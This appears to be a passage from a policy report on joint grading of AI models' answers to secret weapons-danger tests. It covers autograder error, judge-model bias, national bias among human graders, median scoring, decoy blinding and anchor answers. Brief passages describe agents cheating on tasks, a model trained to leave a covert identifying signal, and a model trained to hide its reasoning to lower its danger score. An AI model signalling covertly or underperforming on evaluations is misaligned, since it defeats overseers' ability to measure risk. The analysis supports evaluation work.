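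The experiments tested five ways of instructing an autograder. The simplest, the single rubric, puts the instructions, scoring scale and answer into one request for a score. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The list-of-items method scores one rubric item at a time and adds up the points. Criteria decomposition breaks a general rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, each with its own weight. The fifth method uses DSPy, a software tool that repeatedly rewords the instructions and keeps the wording that works best on practice answers written by other models. The autograders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

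Dev and colleagues treated the expert marks as correct. For each method, they calculated the average difference between the autograder's mark and the experts' mark as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale of 1 to 6, an average difference of half a point is an error of 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

The single rubric did best overall. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric had an error of 0.098, against 0.346 for Prometheus, an older open model trained specifically for grading. On TwistDNA, its error was 0.038, against 0.129 for GPT-4.1 nano, a cheaper model. The study's main figure, a cut in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from these comparisons. It measures improvement over weaker autograders and does not compare the method with human graders.

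Most of the more elaborate methods did no better, and some did much worse. When a model rewrote the HarmBench rubric in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rose to 0.436, higher than the old grading model's. Dev and colleagues suspect that the extra detail added noise, and that DSPy fitted its instructions too closely to practice answers unlike the real ones. This may suit rival governments, since one page of agreed instructions is far easier to inspect than a chain of models rewriting each other's work.

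Dev and colleagues ran a small pilot comparing GPT-4.1 with non-expert human graders. Three research assistants, none with more than introductory university biology, marked all 48 biology answers using the same rubric as the biologists. Their average error was 0.187, against 0.120 for GPT-4.1. After Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The pilot was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about eight points. On the essays, where three administrative assistants marked 47 each, GPT-4.1's error was three points lower than theirs, a statistically significant difference.

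A research assistant took about four hours to grade the biology answers, which cost $240 at RAND's rate of $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 graded them in 16 seconds for about 16 cents, making it 1,500 times cheaper and 900 times faster. The ratio for the essays was similar. Even at the pay rates of an online crowd-work platform, human graders would have cost 400 times more than GPT-4.1 on the biology set. These figures exclude the cost of having experts mark some answers first, so that the autograder can be checked against them. A government testing a rival on secret questions would have to pay for that, as well as for guards, clearances and secure rooms.

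RAND's results don't show that an autograder could replace a cleared grader. RAND judged the autograders against the experts' marks, so no autograder could score better than the experts. The experts' marks were also imperfect, since those for biology were averages of three people's opinions. The biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and weak model, and weak answers may be easier to mark than good ones.

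The autograders in the RAND study are also out of date. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because of their cost and because their marks are harder to reproduce. By November 2026, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) was using GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 as independent judges of code, with an adjudicating model that reread the evidence and could overrule all three. Newer judges presumably make fewer mistakes, but nobody outside government can say how many fewer they make on secret weapons questions.

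### Agreement in other expert work

Experts agree only moderately in other fields too. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of models on real work from 44 occupations, had professionals compare pieces of work without telling them which ones a model had produced. Each comparison took over an hour on average. If one grader preferred the model's work and another called it a tie, that counted as half an agreement. By this measure, experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time, and OpenAI's autograder agreed with them 65.7 percent.

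The five-point gap probably understates the difference in skill. If one piece of work in each pair is always truly better and graders make independent mistakes, experts who agree 70.8 percent of the time are right about 82 percent of the time. An autograder that agrees with them 65.7 percent of the time is right only about 74 percent of the time. These are rough estimates that ignore ties. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, and they had to leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the autograder couldn't mark them reliably, for example when a task needed internet access.

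The researchers also had trouble hiding which model had written what, and a joint panel might too. They removed model names from the files, but the models had recognisable habits, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

Some medical researchers based their autograder's pass mark on how human graders perform. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three chief physicians in China marked answers to 159 questions on 53 conditions. None had helped write the rubrics, and none could see the others' marks or the autograder's. Their majority vote became the reference mark. The researchers would accept the autograder if it did at least as well against that reference as the lower quartile of the physicians, or if the physicians' average fell within the autograder's margin of error. Two governments could agree on a similar rule before a test,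 perhaps more easily than on any single mark, but they would still need a panel of experts to set the reference.

Experts can disagree even more about research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent some papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of those papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. Conference reviewers often have only a few hours for a paper and may know little about its exact subject, so they might agree more if they had more time and were better matched to papers.

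Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' own authors then graded what the agents wrote. They gave the two attempts 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

AI reviewers found many of the same faults as Kirgis and colleagues, but were worse at judging which ones mattered and listed fatal faults alongside minor complaints. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewers recognised poor work or simply rejected everything. They would have needed some good papers to find out. Tests of autograders on weapons answers have the same problem, since an autograder that fails every answer will look accurate if the model under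 test is weak.

### Errors that lean one way

Two autograders that agree with an expert equally often can distort a total score by very different amounts. If an autograder and an expert disagree on 12 of the fifty answers, and each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel and the two totals will typically differ by three or four points. If the autograder is more generous in all 12, its total is 12 points higher. Kappa may be similar in both cases.

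Autograders seem to be biased. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists several biases that researchers have reported, such as giving higher marks to models from the same family, to longer answers, and to answers with a particular style or certain keywords. Patwardhan and colleagues saw something like the same-family bias. Their autograder, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed less well with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models.

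In a test for dangerous knowledge, high marks mean danger, so an American judge model that preferred American writing would make American models look more dangerous and Chinese models look safer. The Chinese owner might welcome the lower score, but the American evaluator should worry that it understates the danger.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, the technical paper behind the institute's article, give a way to separate leaning from noise. They fit a statistical model in which each mark depends on a baseline, on who graded the answer, on which model wrote it, and on the particular pairing of grader and model:

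g(expected mark) = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × (grader × model)

The function g converts the marking scale into a form that suits the sum. If β₁ is clearly different from zero, one grader is stricter than the other overall. If β₃ is clearly different from zero, the grader treats one model differently from the rest. The method also gives an uncertainty range for each coefficient, which helps when there are only a few dozen answers. Dubois and colleagues illustrate it with simulated marks, so their paper gives no rates of bias for real autograders. A joint panel could look for national bias by using the grader's nationality in place of the grader in the same equation.

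*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) describes how a judge model's verdict on an answer depends partly on the answers before it in the batch and on where the batch begins. The usual remedy is to mark the answers several times in shuffled orders and average the results. Inside a secure enclave this takes almost no extra effort, although the two governments would have to agree on the shuffling code as well as the rubric.

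Autograders have an advantage when answer keys must stay secret. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, uses language models to search long records of AI agents' work for signs of cheating. The models raised many false alarms at first, but became significantly more reliable after CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task. An evaluator could likewise load its whole answer key into an enclave for an autograder to use, and foreign experts would learn nothing from it as long as the enclave stayed secure. Human graders from a rival state would get a rubric with the best parts missing. An autograder with the full key could therefore grade more accurately than a better-trained person without it.

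CAISI still has people check what its automated reviewers flag. It deliberately started with reviewers that flagged too much, and relied on people to remove the false alarms. Such a reviewer could, for example, flag every success that didn't match the expected solution. The same division of work would suit a panel that calls in people only for answers a machine can't settle.

### Judge models checked in several countries

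Governments have already checked judge models together, though only among friendly states. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China hasn't joined, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One aim of an early exercise on languages, which members presented in Paris in February 2025, was to compare AI evaluators with human ones, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm into ten languages. A judge model scored the replies, and each institute then had people review both the replies and the judge's verdicts in its own language.

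The judge model disagreed materially with the human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies. By one tally, the model and the experts disagreed on nearly 19 percent of the Japanese replies and on more than 5 percent in at least six languages. The exercise's own report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), describes judge models as promising for a baseline but says human oversight is necessary, especially where harm is subtle or the signals are mixed.

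A later exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested AI agents in nine languages on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the method. The exercise used two judge models instead of one to measure more reliably how well such judges perform, and people annotated results to check the judges' evaluations. The judges often disagreed with the human annotators, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that such judges can't yet reliably replace people in assessing what an agent did.

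Disagreement with a human doesn't always mean that the automated grader is wrong. After a further test with South Korea, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) noted that automated and human marks may differ because people hold different opinions about a task and its context. For example, deciding whether an agent has handled private data carelessly depends partly on what the grader considers private. Automated graders can do well on simpler decisions. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, GPT-4o sorted replies into categories such as safe and unsafe, and its kappa against bilingual annotators averaged 0.64. That is higher than the kappa between the two Japanese physicians, though the task was probably easier.

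These exercises are weaker evidence for a joint panel than they first appear. In the exercise on ten languages, each institute marked only the answers in its own language, so the results can't show whether a French and a Japanese grader would give the same answer the same mark. The reviewers needed to know a language and recognise harm, which is a very different skill from judging whether a chemical procedure would work. *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's own guidance for outside testers, leaves out tests that need specialist expertise.

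That guidance warns that automated scoring can push evaluators towards whatever is easy for a machine to mark. A state that refused to let foreign experts read any answers might therefore drop its most revealing questions. The guidance also recommends checking automated marks against human judgement on a representative sample. When the answers are secret, a larger sample is more likely to catch errors but reveals more of the rival's output. If an autograder has mismarked five of fifty answers, experts who check ten at random will miss all five mistakes about 31 percent of the time. If they check twenty, the chance falls to about 7 percent, but they read 12,000 words instead of 6,000.

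### Answers that experts can't check

The experiments so far rely on careful experts being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which may stop being true as models improve. A model might propose a production route that no chemist on the panel has seen, with sound-looking reasons that none of them can confirm or refute. The graders would then be guessing, but they might still agree if they all distrust unfamiliar ideas. If the model were right, the panel would fail a correct answer and both governments would believe the result, which is worse than having no grade.

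Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other less about the work of stronger models than about that of weaker ones, which fits this worry. Graders may struggle more as the work gets better. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest a less alarming explanation, that poor work is easy to tell from a professional's, so everybody rejects it. Two good pieces of work can divide competent judges who understand both. Their figures can't separate these explanations.

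The worry applies less to questions that already have an answer key. The evaluator's scientists have done the classified experiment, so they can check the model's answer even if the model reasons better than they do. The worry applies most to answers the key doesn't cover, which are also the ones an autograder is most likely to pass on to human graders. A stronger judge model might help with those, but a judge as capable as the model under test could well come from the same company, or from a rival with an interest in the result.

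Graders can also take much longer. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, paper authors had spent months on their questions before they saw an agent's attempt, and their reviews took days. A weapons panel could have graders work on a question for a week or two before they read the model's answer. This would be practical for only a handful of questions, and Kirgis and colleagues covered just two papers. They also warn that authors may prefer their own approach to the agent's, and scientists who wrote an answer key could do the same. The method gives the evaluator's staff an advantage because they have already put in the time, and a neutral expert new to the question could hardly catch up in a week.

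Experiments can sometimes settle a dispute that argument can't. If the disputed claim is that a reaction stays stable at a certain temperature, a technician can run the reaction. Where the real substance is too dangerous, or a treaty forbids making it, chemists may be able to test one step with a harmless substitute, though a substitute never behaves exactly like the original. Such tests can take weeks. They are also hard to trust if one state runs them alone, because it could report whatever result suited it. A joint test would teach both states whether the method works, so a government might reasonably prefer to leave the question open.

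A rubric can also ask whether the answer justifies each step with a known reaction, a correct calculation or a source that someone can look up, instead of whether the whole procedure would work. An expert who couldn't have invented the route may still notice that step six assumes something step four ruled out. But a grader who judges each step correctly 95 percent of the time will get all ten steps of a long answer right only about 60 percent of the time. In RAND's tests of machine graders on the biology answers, marking one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 but raised GPT-4.1's slightly, from 0.120 to 0.144.

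Marking steps also measures how well a model explains its reasoning, which is different from how dangerous it is. A model may give correct instructions without its reasons, and a small group that followed them would succeed whether or not an expert found them well argued. An owner could train its model to leave out its reasons, which would lower the score without making the model safer. The evaluator would have to ask the model follow-up questions and treat a refusal to explain as a warning sign.

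A panel can also allow its graders to say that they don't know. If they pass 26 of 50 answers, fail 16 and say they can't judge the other 8, the score is somewhere between 26 and 34. Governments that set the danger line at 30 would have to decide in advance how to treat such a range, and the model's owner and the evaluator would want opposite rules. The number of unjudged answers would also be worth publishing, because if it rose from one version of a model to the next, both governments would know that their experts were falling behind.

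## Experiments and records on national bias in judging

Graders who work for rival governments may lean in opposite directions when the right grade is unclear. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied this kind of bias among experts hired by opposing sides, and economists have studied it among judges from many countries who score the same performance.

### Experts who know who hired them

Some American states can keep a sex offender in custody after his sentence ends if a court finds him likely to offend again. The prosecution and the defence often hire their own experts to assess the risk. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files. They let some believe they worked for the defence and others for the prosecution. The experts came from several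 states and did the work in exchange for a two-day training workshop, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

Each expert scored four offenders on two standard risk scales. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher scores. The gap between the groups was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, if scores follow a bell curve, a typical expert on the prosecution's side scored the offender higher than about 80 percent of the experts on the defence's side did. The researchers decided which side each expert believed they were working for, so the gap can't have come from lawyers picking sympathetic experts. But the experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side's scores were more accurate.

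The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports a much larger gap on the more subjective of the two scales. This is a problem for a panel that rates the danger of a page of chemistry from 0 to 6, because that rating is subjective unless the rubric is very detailed.

Arbitration, in which private judges settle a dispute outside the courts, looks more like a joint panel. In disputes between foreign investors and governments, each party usually appoints one of three arbitrators, and the third presides. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used survey experiments to test whether the appointment itself affects an arbitrator's decision. They told some arbitrators which party had appointed them and did not tell others, then asked how the parties should split the costs of the case. Professional arbitrators tended to favour the party that had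 appointed them. The case was imaginary, though, and participants had nothing to gain or lose. In real cases, arbitrators may be more careful because colleagues read their decisions, or less careful because they want the same party to hire them again.

Puig separates this affiliation effect from a selection effect, in which a party appoints someone who already agrees with it. In *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2016), he proposes hiding from arbitrators which party chose them, and explains that this can directly reduce only the affiliation effect. A reader, Florence Jaeger, doubted that it would do even that, because she thought an arbitrator would soon work out from the facts and legal questions whose side he had been chosen to take.

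Cleared graders always know who employs them. A panel can try to hide whose model wrote an answer, but it can't stop a government from choosing graders who already think the rival's models are dangerous or its own are safe.

### Judges who mark their compatriots

International sport offers a much larger record. Several judges from different countries mark the same performance, so researchers can compare the mark a judge gives a compatriot with the marks from the rest of the panel. The quality of the performance affects all the marks, so it cancels out in the comparison.

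*National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) found significant national bias in aerobic, artistic and rhythmic gymnastics but none in acrobatics or trampoline. Some judges' bias was two or three times the ordinary error of an average judge, but bias changed the medallists in only one artistic gymnastics final. Judges didn't mark down their own athletes' direct competitors, although a study of the 1984 Olympics, cited in Heiniger and Mercier's companion paper *Judging the Judges* (2018), had found that judges there did. If graders of AI models behave like the more recent gymnastics judges, the owner's graders will protect their own model more than the rival's graders attack it, and the score will be too low.

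*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) covers 29,383 marks from 2013 to 2024 in freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a long snow channel and judges mark each run from 0 to 100. In the earlier seasons, when every mark counted, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than their colleagues gave the same run, only about a sixth of the usual spread between judges. In men's finals, where more was at stake, the gap was 29 percent of the spread. A judge's mark for a compatriot was also the highest on the five-person panel about 28 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

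Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that Olympic judges seemed to vary their bias according to the stakes, the scrutiny and how subjective the mark was. Ski jumping judges compensated for colleagues who favoured their own athletes, while figure skating judges appeared to trade votes and judge in blocs. Honest taste doesn't easily explain these changes in behaviour. A preference for compatriots can still be honest, since judges may admire the style that coaches in their own country teach, and a chemist may find a method more plausible because she learned something like it as a student.

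Part of the difference seems to come from who chooses the judges. Biased ski jumping judges were less likely to reach the Olympics, and biased figure skating judges were more likely to. Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014) quotes Zitzewitz's explanation that ski jumping's international federation selects its judges, while skating lets national federations choose, and they pick the most biased ones. He suspected that pressure from home made some skating judges more biased than they wanted to be. Governments choose cleared graders much as the skating federations choose judges, and they have far more power over the people they choose. Each government could nominate, say, ten experts and let the other pick two, which would weaken the selection effect if both sides' security services accepted the arrangement.

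The 2026 Winter Olympics produced a dispute over national bias in ice dance judging. In the free dance, the second part of the event, five of the nine judges preferred the American pair, Madison Chock and Evan Bates, according to CBS Sports' *ISU backs French judge's controversial score* (2026). Three others narrowly preferred the French pair, but the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, put her compatriots nearly eight points ahead. According to AP's *ISU defends Olympic ice dance scoring after French judge's margin swings gold* (2026), the Americans would have won gold without her marks. The International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's governing body, said that a range of scores was normal and that it had full confidence in the marks. One contest can't show whether Dabouis was biased or simply saw a better performance, so researchers need thousands of marks.

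### Votes in courts and arbitration

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has judges of many nationalities. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that its judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, found the same preference for home or appointing states in cases from 2005 to 2016. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used the court's divided votes up to January 2023 to place each judge on a political scale, and found that the judges divided along lines similar to their governments' votes in the United Nations General Assembly.

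These results are harder to interpret than the sports results because legal disputes have no agreed right answer. A judge may vote for her own country because it has the better argument. Governments also tend to appoint lawyers whose view of international law resembles their own, so a judge can vote with her government without taking instructions from it. An answer key would give a grading panel agreed right answers, at least for the questions it covers.

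Van den Berg (2015) recalls his survey of about 150 published decisions in investment arbitration, in which nearly every dissenting opinion by a party-appointed arbitrator favoured the party that had appointed the dissenter. Honest arbitrators whom the parties had chosen for their opinions would produce the same pattern, because an arbitrator dissents only after losing the vote, and the losing party's appointee is the one most likely to have lost it. Only 34 of the 150 decisions had a dissenting opinion, according to Brower's defence of party appointments, *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*. In the other 116, the losing party's appointee published no disagreement.

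*A question of impartiality*, a later study by Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay, covered 117 dissents by 87 arbitrators. The number of dissents was not significantly linked to the arbitrators' nationality, but it was linked to appointment by the losing party. This is little evidence on whether arbitrators favour their own countries, since the study counts dissents and not the countries they helped. It does suggest that a Swiss chemist whom Washington hires shouldn't count as neutral just because she is Swiss.

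Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, calls most of the empirical claims about biased arbitrators "deeply flawed". She also argues that some bias is inevitable because the law often doesn't dictate one answer. That argument applies less to chemistry, where a reaction either works or doesn't, but it still applies to questions such as how much a paragraph would help an amateur. The experiments are better evidence than the records of votes because everyone in them judged the same case and the researchers assigned each person to a side.

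### Combining five marks

In a hypothetical example, a joint panel of five marks one answer on a danger scale from 0 (useless) to 6 (a complete and workable method). The rival's two graders both give 5, the owner's two both give 2, and a neutral grader gives 4. The mean is 18 ÷ 5, or 3.6. The median, the middle mark when all five are in order, is 4. The three-point gap between the two sides is much wider than one would expect from the experiments, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

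The table shows how the result changes if people mark differently. The trimmed mean drops one highest and one lowest mark and averages the other three.

| | Rival's graders | Owner's graders | Neutral | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First marks | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Owner shades harder | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Both go to the limit | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4 |
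| Neutral sides with rival | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Neutral marks far too low | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 |

If the governments treat an answer as dangerous at 3.5 or above, the owner's graders can turn it from dangerous to safe under the mean by lowering their marks from 2 to 0. The rival's graders can't undo this, since they have only one point left to add. If both sides go to the limit and the neutral gives n, the mean is

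(6 + 6 + 0 + 0 + n) / 5 = 2.4 + 0.2n

As n increases from 0 to 6, the mean rises only from 2.4 to 3.6, so a harmless answer and a complete weapons method would differ by 1.2 points.

Under the median rule, shading harder achieves nothing here. If the neutral's mark lies between the two sides' marks, it is the result, whether the owner's graders give 2 or 0. The owner's graders affect the result only when the neutral's mark is below both sides' marks, as in the last row, where the result is 2 instead of 1. The two sides' marks therefore limit how far the neutral can move the result, but this limit disappears if both sides give extreme marks.

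In theory, the median discourages exaggeration. Krumer and colleagues describe a 1980 proof by Hervé Moulin that, under a median rule, voters do best by stating their true preference, provided that each has one favourite outcome and likes others less the further they are from it. In a laboratory experiment, Puppe and Rollmann found more sincere votes under the median than under the mean. In another, Louis and colleagues found that people still misreported, but those who did stayed closer to their true preference as the rule discarded more of the extremes.

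Moulin's proof is of limited use to a grading panel because it concerns what voters want, while graders are supposed to report what is true. An owner's grader who wants the lowest possible danger score is stating that preference sincerely when she gives every answer a 0. Taking the median limits the harm she does but gives her no reason to mark accurately. Only concern for her reputation or the risk of being caught might give her one.

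The freeski judges offer some evidence on reputation. From the 2018/19 season, the International Ski Federation added a sixth judge, and occasionally a seventh, and dropped the highest and lowest marks. Its published results show the dropped marks crossed out, so everyone can see which judges gave them. After the change, judges favoured compatriots by only 0.125 points, which can't be told apart from zero. The fall of 0.240 points could be due to chance. It was clear in men's finals, where the bias dropped from 0.635 to 0.105, but almost absent in women's finals. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the extra judge could explain at most a 20 percent fall in their measure of bias, and they attribute most of the rest to the rule on dropped marks. A season later, the federation also introduced an automatic alert for outlying marks, which may explain part of the fall.

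Dropping the highest and lowest marks doesn't completely cancel a biased one. If four judges give a skier 86, 87, 88 and 90 and the skier's compatriot gives 95, the panel drops the 95 and the 86 but keeps the 90. Had the compatriot given 87, the panel would have dropped the 90. Figure skating already drops extreme marks, and the French judge's scores still decided a gold medal.

The rule works even less well on a panel with two graders from each side. It removes one 5 and one 2 from the first row of the table and leaves another of each, so the result hardly changes. Freeski allowed only one judge per country, and bias on such a panel is much easier to correct for than bias on a panel split between two sides.

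### The power of the neutral grader

Using the median gives the neutral grader far more influence than any other panelist. If he raises his score from 4 to 5 in the table, the mean rises by 0.2 and the median by a whole point. A government trying to influence the result therefore has one obvious person to bribe, threaten or flatter. In the first section's test of 100 rubric points, the neutral grader would decide all 15 arguable points if each side's graders voted together.

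Removing extreme marks can also make deals between judges easier. Zitzewitz concluded that ski jumping and figure skating both drop too many marks, which discards information and may help skating judges trade votes. On a panel with two graders from each side and one neutral, one side and the neutral form a majority and control the median, however strongly the other two object.

A neutral grader may be biased even without a bribe. If third-country graders resemble the judges Posner and de Figueiredo studied, those from rich countries may favour the richer power. Dyevre's results suggest that a grader's marks could follow his government's position in world politics. Experiments with arbitrators also found sympathy for the weaker side. *The David Effect* (2017), which reports on 257 arbitrators, found that they were more likely to make the loser repay a winning state's legal costs if the state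 was poor than if it was wealthy. A neutral grader might similarly give a small company's model the benefit of the doubt when he wouldn't do the same for a giant's.

If the governments kept a record of the neutral's marks and dismissed him for always helping one side, he might mark less accurately. Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, show in a theoretical model that an arbitrator whose past decisions are public may decide a case wrongly if the right decision would make him look biased. For example, a neutral who has correctly sided with the rival on nine disputed answers in a row might side with the owner on the tenth just to look fair. The governments would get better marks by judging him on anchor answers, whose correct scores they had already agreed on, than by counting how often each side won.

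Neutral graders still wouldn't necessarily split every difference. Disputing's *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* describes experiments that cast doubt on the common belief that arbitrators do so. It also reports that arbitrators often decide by intuition, although they did no worse than the national judges in earlier research.

Appointing three neutrals instead of one makes it harder to rig the result. If all three give marks between those of the two sides, the median of the seven marks is the middle neutral's. A government that bribed one neutral could then move the result only as far as the next neutral's mark. Three neutrals would also correct some of one another's honest mistakes. The drawback is that two more foreigners will have read everything.

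The graders would also have to mark before they talk. *Judging the Judges* refers to evidence of a conformity bias among gymnastics judges who can see one another's scores. *Motivations of individual judges and how they act as a group* reports that a committed national judge in an international court can pull the whole bench towards his country's position during deliberation. Taking the median doesn't protect against this, because persuasion changes the neutral's own mark. If the graders lock their marks before any discussion and can revise them afterwards, the enclave could keep both sets. Comparing them would show whether a neutral regularly moved towards the same side after discussion, although that side might just have had the better chemists.

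### Hiding whose model wrote the answer

If all fifty answers come from the rival's model, removing its name doesn't blind the graders, because they already know whose model they are testing. Blinding them requires mixing in decoy answers from other sources, such as models from the graders' own country, models anyone can download, or human chemists. The graders should know that some answers are decoys but not which ones.

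Even then, a model's style can give it away, as OpenAI found when it compared professional work. A grader would notice habits such as frequent numbered warnings, an odd order of steps, or units and references common in one country's textbooks. The owner's graders have an advantage because they have probably used the model for months. The owner could even train it to leave a harmless-looking signal, such as always giving the temperature before the time.

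How much bias remains after blinding depends on how often graders correctly guess which model wrote an answer. Suppose half the answers are decoys, and an owner's grader takes one point off whenever she thinks her country's model wrote the answer. If she guesses right 70 percent of the time, she lowers the real answers by 0.7 points on average and the decoys by 0.3, a difference of 0.4. If she guesses at random, the difference is zero. If she guesses right 90 percent of the time, the difference is 0.8, so blinding has removed only a fifth of the bias in the comparison.

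In general, if she takes off s points and guesses right with probability r, the difference is (2r − 1)s. Even a perfectly blinded grader lowers the real answers' scores by half a point in this example, because she still suspects half of them. The decoys help only if the governments compare the real answers' scores with the decoys' scores.

A program inside the enclave could rewrite every answer in the same plain format before anyone reads it. This would remove some habits and most deliberate signals, but it might also correct a mistake or blur a detail that decides whether the method works. Both governments would have to trust the program almost as much as an autograder. A fixed form with boxes for materials, steps and expected results would be simpler, though an experienced grader could still learn something from the choice of method.

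Decoys also add to the graders' reading and can create a security risk. Fifty would double the reading to 60,000 words. If the evaluator's own best model writes some of them, the rival's graders learn what that model can do with the evaluator's secret questions. Downloadable models avoid this problem but may write answers so weak that the graders recognize them as decoys at once.

In *Blind appointments in arbitration*, Puig calls blinding a promising way to reduce bias, then discusses similar practical problems. He proposes hiding the employer, however, and nobody appears to have tested decoys on graders from rival states.

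### Anchors, reasons and appeals

Anchor answers, whose scores both governments agree on beforehand, test the graders directly. The enclave mixes in an answer that both governments agree deserves a 4, and a grader who gives it a 2 has to explain why. Both sides must know the question to agree on the score, so the evaluator can use only questions that aren't secret or that it is ready to retire. The graders must not recognise the anchors, or they will grade those fairly and skew the rest.

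The smaller the bias a panel wants to catch, the more anchors it needs. A standard rule of thumb for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real bias is about (2.8 ÷ d)² anchors, where d is the bias in standard deviations of the grader's ordinary error. The widest gap in the forensic experiment, 0.85, would take about 11 anchors to detect if one side accounted for all of it, and about 43 if each side accounted for half. The freeski judges' bias of 0.16 would take about 300 anchors for each grader. A panel could therefore use anchors to catch crude cheating but not the mild bias that most judges show, which would matter mainly when the total fell close to the danger line.

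Written reasons might discourage graders from shading marks, because they have to defend a low mark to people who understand the subject. But graders might choose the mark first, especially if experts decide as intuitively as the arbitrators did, and they can usually find a respectable reason for it afterwards. Reasons work better when the rubric asks about specific steps, since a colleague can check whether the answer omitted a solvent but not a general impression of danger. The larger bias on the subjective forensic scale gives some support to this approach, as does Zitzewitz's finding that judges adjust their bias to how subjective the mark is.

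Skating's reform suggests that detailed rules may not be enough to prevent disputes over judging. At the 2002 Olympics, allegations that a French judge had traded her vote led to her suspension and a shared gold medal for the Canadian pair who had come second. Two years later the ISU replaced marks out of 6.0 with the system in use during the 2026 dispute, which scores each element against a base value and gives separate marks for skating skill and performance.

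The skaters in 2026 had little recourse once the ISU stood by the marks. In October the ISU was preparing to discuss whether to let skaters challenge marks, according to *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026), an article on the Russian news site Lenta.ru that cites the head of the ISU's technical committee for single and pair skating. So there is not yet evidence from skating of how well appeals work.

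On a grading panel, each appeal would show a disputed answer to at least one more expert, and a government with unlimited appeals would challenge every mark it disliked. Each side could start with three appeals and lose one each time an appeal failed. The neutral who gave the original mark shouldn't hear the appeal, so the panel would need another neutral with the right knowledge. Both sides should have to file their appeals before the enclave releases the total. Otherwise, if the danger line is 30 and the total is 31, the model's owner would know that it needs to overturn only two marks and could challenge the two weakest.

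## The record of joint and neutral inspection between rivals

Governments have let foreign experts stand at the gates of missile factories, weigh uranium near machines hidden from their view, and test samples in chemical plants. These inspections are the nearest thing to field evidence on how a grading room might work. The relevant facts in each case are how much the inspectors saw, how the host hid the rest, and what leaked or broke down.

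### At the gates of missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 300 to 3,400 miles. Officers and technicians from each country inspected the other's missile bases and watched it destroy the missiles. Each government could also post up to 30 monitors outside one of the other's factories, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city in the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna, a small town in Utah.

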